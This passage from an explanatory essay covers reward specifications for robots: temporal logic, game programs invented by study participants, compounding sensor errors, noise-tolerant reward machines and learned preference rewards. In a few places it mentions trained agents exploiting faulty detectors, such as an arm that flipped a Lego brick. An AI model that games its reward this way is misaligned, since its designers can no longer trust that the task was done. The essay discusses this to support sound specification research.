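This replaces the task people found hardest with one that needs no logic. However, the demonstration used a simulated teacher, and the method assumes that the teacher knows the right specification. Each answer removes every formula that conflicts with it, so one wrong answer can remove the correct formula. A user who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake.

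The method also can't compensate for missing predicates. If a rough delivery and a gentle one have the same labels, no answer can help the method tell them apart.

### Games that people invented

In the temporal logic studies, researchers chose what the formulas were about, whereas *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) let participants choose. The researchers put each participant in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants described their games in ordinary English and could play and revise them. The researchers then translated 98 games by hand into a small programming language based on the notation used in automated planning.

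The language has words for time that are closer to English than LTL is. "Once" means that a condition holds at one step, "hold" means that it lasts until the next condition begins, and "then" puts them in order. A throw looks like this:

1. Once: the player is holding the ball.
2. Hold: the player is not holding the ball, and the ball is moving.
3. Once: the ball is not moving.

Davidson and colleagues found this more convenient than writing LTL. If h means that the player is holding the ball and m that it is moving, the same throw in LTL is

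h ∧ X((¬h ∧ m) U ¬m)

Under the usual definition of "until", the second part can be true immediately, so a player who holds a ball still for two steps counts as having thrown it. Davidson and colleagues rule this out by requiring the first part to hold for at least one step before the second. Even then, dropping the ball counts as a throw, because the ball is held, then loose and moving, then still.

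About two dozen predicates covered all 98 games. The most common were "the agent holds" (327 uses), "in motion" (312), "on" (165) and "in" (121). This is some evidence that people often care about objects and relations when they set themselves goals, as supporters of predicate goals would expect. No predicate on the list concerns speed or force, and "in motion" is true of a ball at any speed.

It is weak evidence about manner, though. The researchers had asked for games with a score, and left out six that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex to model. They say they excluded games that needed too much subjective interpretation, which might well have ruled out a game scored on graceful throwing. They also don't see an obvious way to write a goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program.

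Ignoring which objects were involved, the games combined the predicates in 126 different structures, half of which appeared only once. These one-off structures made up about 12% of all uses, so by the Good-Turing estimate about 12% of the structures used in further games would be new. A fixed set of sentence patterns would therefore lack the one needed fairly often, even if the predicates themselves were enough.

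The researchers checked their translations with a second program, modelled on reward machines, that turns each translated game into a finite-state machine and scores recordings of people playing. Of the 249 components in the 98 games, 226 were satisfied by at least one participant. Another 11 were possible but difficult to satisfy, and the remaining 12 involved conditions that the program didn't handle.

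Only 56 of the 98 inventors satisfied every part of their own game. The remaining 42 may have played badly or lost interest, since they weren't paid to succeed, or the translation may have been wrong. Asking inventors to score a few borderline runs of their own games would help distinguish these explanations.

### How small detection errors add up

Even a correctly translated formula needs a program that can detect when its predicates are true. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that writing rewards as programs shifts much of the difficulty to choosing features and getting reliable access to the state. Exact positions are available in a simulator, but on a real robot designers often compare a sensor reading with a hand-chosen threshold.

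Suppose "slow" is true when the hand moves at less than 0.2 m/s, and the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. A hand that moves steadily at 0.19 m/s obeys the rule, but each reading has a 16% chance of being 0.2 m/s or higher. If the errors are independent, a run with 20 readings has a 97% chance of at least one false violation of G slow. At 0.17 m/s, the chance falls to about 3%. The speed limit in practice is therefore lower than the one in the formula, and a reader can't work it out without knowing about the sensor.

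"Always" is particularly sensitive to detection errors because a single one is enough to break it. An edge detector with a false alarm rate of only 0.1% per step has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 200 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. With "eventually", one false detection can mark a task as complete when the robot never did it.

False alarms also affect how the robot does the task. In the earlier example, the swat finished at step 50 and the careful push at step 200. If each step has a 1% chance of a false edge alarm that ends the run without reward, the swat has a 61% chance of finishing and the push has a 13% chance. Discounting with γ = 0.99 produced the same numbers. A noisy detector therefore gives the robot a reason to hurry, even if the designer removed discounting to avoid that.

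The designer could require three alarms in a row. If errors are independent, this reduces the chance of a false violation in 200 steps to about 0.02%, but it also misses very short touches. Errors in real sensors often aren't independent, because a shadow that causes a camera error at one step will probably cause another at the next. Training can also lead an agent into situations where the detector is wrong, as it did with the arm that flipped the Lego brick.

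### Reward machines that allow for doubt

A detector's positive reports are less reliable when the event is rare. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee detector that is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. Two of the 108 cells in their grid have coffee machines. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the agent would be at a coffee machine 200 times. The detector would detect coffee on 198 of those visits and raise 106 false alarms on the other 10,600, so only 65% of its coffee reports would be correct. For an equally accurate office detector, the figure is 48%, because the office occupies a single cell.

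The Prob-IRM method keeps a probability for every state of the reward machine instead of treating each report as a fact. After one report of coffee, it might put 65% on "has coffee" and 35% on "still needs coffee", and the agent uses both probabilities to choose its actions. The method also infers the reward machine itself from noisy runs, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three grid tasks and three tasks with moving balls. In each task, they made the sensor for the first event unreliable (two sensors in one task). When a sensor's report was 90% likely to be correct, Prob-IRM performed about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written machine. At 80%, it did worse on the hardest grid task. An older method that treats every label as correct did well on the grid tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

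Applying a simple threshold to the reports was less dependable than keeping their probabilities. When the reports were 80% reliable, accepting those with a probability above 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every report, so the agent learned nothing.

Long tasks remained difficult. With sensors that were 80% accurate, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. If each of five events has an 80% chance of being labeled correctly, only 33% of successful runs have all five labels correct.

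Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial noise with trained classifiers. The classifiers' average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the event. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent with the hand-written machine, but neither reached the best possible performance.

When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the inferred machine worked better than the correct one. In the correct machine, small probabilities that the task was finished accumulated over the run and could end it too early. They accumulated more slowly in the inferred machine. This result complicates the case for readable specifications, because the machine that is easiest to learn from may not describe the task accurately.

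The method reduces the need for reliable detectors during a run because it can learn from labels that are sometimes wrong. But the learner must still know for certain when the run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is watching.

Noise in the reward itself is an easier problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) use the example of an agent that mines ore and sells it at a varying price. Ordinary methods for inferring reward machines either find no machine that fits the varying payments or build a huge one that fits the noise. A stochastic reward machine gives each transition a range of possible rewards. Corazza and colleagues prove that two such machines lead to the same best policy if their average rewards match for every sequence of labels. The inference algorithm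 therefore only has to get the averages right, though it needs to know in advance how widely the rewards can vary.

This could help if an owner's ratings of the same gentle push varied from day to day. It would not correct a false label, which moves the machine into the wrong state and changes which rewards the agent can receive for the rest of the run.

### Writing conditions on the raw measurements

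Krug and Neider remove the separate labelling function in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026). They object that someone has to write one for each environment and make it general enough for many tasks yet specific enough for the current one. Each transition in their symbolic reward machines instead has a formula about the measurements themselves, such as 3 ≤ x ≤ 4 for a robot's position.

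Krug and Neider use linear formulas, which restricts the shapes they can describe. The points within 20 cm of a block form a circle, but a linear formula could require two blocks to be within 20 cm of each other along both the length and width of the table. This describes a square and allows the blocks to be up to about 28 cm apart diagonally. A reader can at least see this in the formula, whereas a predicate called "near" could use either definition without the reader knowing which.

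One of Krug and Neider's algorithms, QSRM, takes a finished reward machine from the user. The other, LSRM, builds one during training. LSRM starts with a single-state machine and compares the rewards the machine predicts with those the agent receives. Each time they differ, it saves the run and looks for a machine that fits all the saved runs. The user can supply possible conditions, or only templates whose numbers the program fills in. Krug and Neider report that their methods match existing reward machine methods and outperform standard reinforcement learning.

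The approach suits robots whose measurements have clear meanings, such as position or speed. A formula about thousands of camera pixels would be no easier to read than a neural network. LSRM also needs an environment that already provides the right rewards, so people can use it to explain a goal but not to choose one.

### Errors in learned rewards

Preference learning doesn't use formulas or named predicates, but it is still subject to human error. People misjudge clips, as OpenAI's evaluators did when a camera angle misled them. The two approaches differ in how easily someone can find the cause of an error.

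| Error | In a written specification | In a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" is missing | Visible to a careful reader who knows the notation | No line to inspect, so it shows up only in behaviour |
| A threshold is too generous | The number is visible if the predicate's definition is included, but the reader must know what it should be | Spread across the network's weights |
| A sensor mistakes a shadow for the edge | Invisible in the formula, but tests of that one predicate can reveal it | Possible if the network uses the same sensor, and harder to isolate |
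| Nobody thought of a condition | Nothing on the page points to it | The reward may include it if it influenced people's choices |

The last row shows the main advantage of learned rewards. An owner who has never thought about spills may still reject a clip that contains one. Written specifications do better in the first two rows, but by less than their supporters tend to assume, because people in the validation studies often overlooked what a formula allowed.

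A formula's readability may now be more useful to software than to people. A program can search for runs that satisfy a formula but break some other rule, and in Song and colleagues' work, a language model found dozens of faults by comparing success tests with their instructions. A learned reward has no written statement of the goal to compare with the instruction, so finding similar faults usually requires training an agent or testing the reward on many clips.

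### Separating bad formulas from bad detectors

An experiment could measure how much each source of error matters. Robot owners would describe a task with a requirement about manner, such as putting away cups gently, and write a specification using any software they liked. An expert would interview them and write a second one. Researchers would then train robots on each specification twice, once with real detectors and once in a simulator that reports every predicate correctly. The owners would judge new runs without knowing which robot they were watching.

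If correct labels raised the owners' approval from 60% to 90% while the expert's formula barely changed it, detection would be the main obstacle. The reverse result would suggest that the main obstacle is writing the formula. If approval stayed low even with both the expert's formula and correct labels, the available predicates would probably be missing something the owners cared about.

Another group of robots would learn from the same owners' comparisons, using the same amount of their time. Each approach also takes effort beyond the owners' time, so the count should include the hours engineers spent building detectors and any recordings or labels used to train the reward model beforehand.

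The researchers should measure detector accuracy on the trained robots' own runs, because a detector that is 99% accurate on ordinary footage can be much less accurate in situations that a robot has learned to exploit. They should also record how long it takes to find and fix each fault. A specification that starts with more errors than a learned reward could still be the better choice if its owner can fix it in minutes, while the learned reward needs a new round of comparisons.
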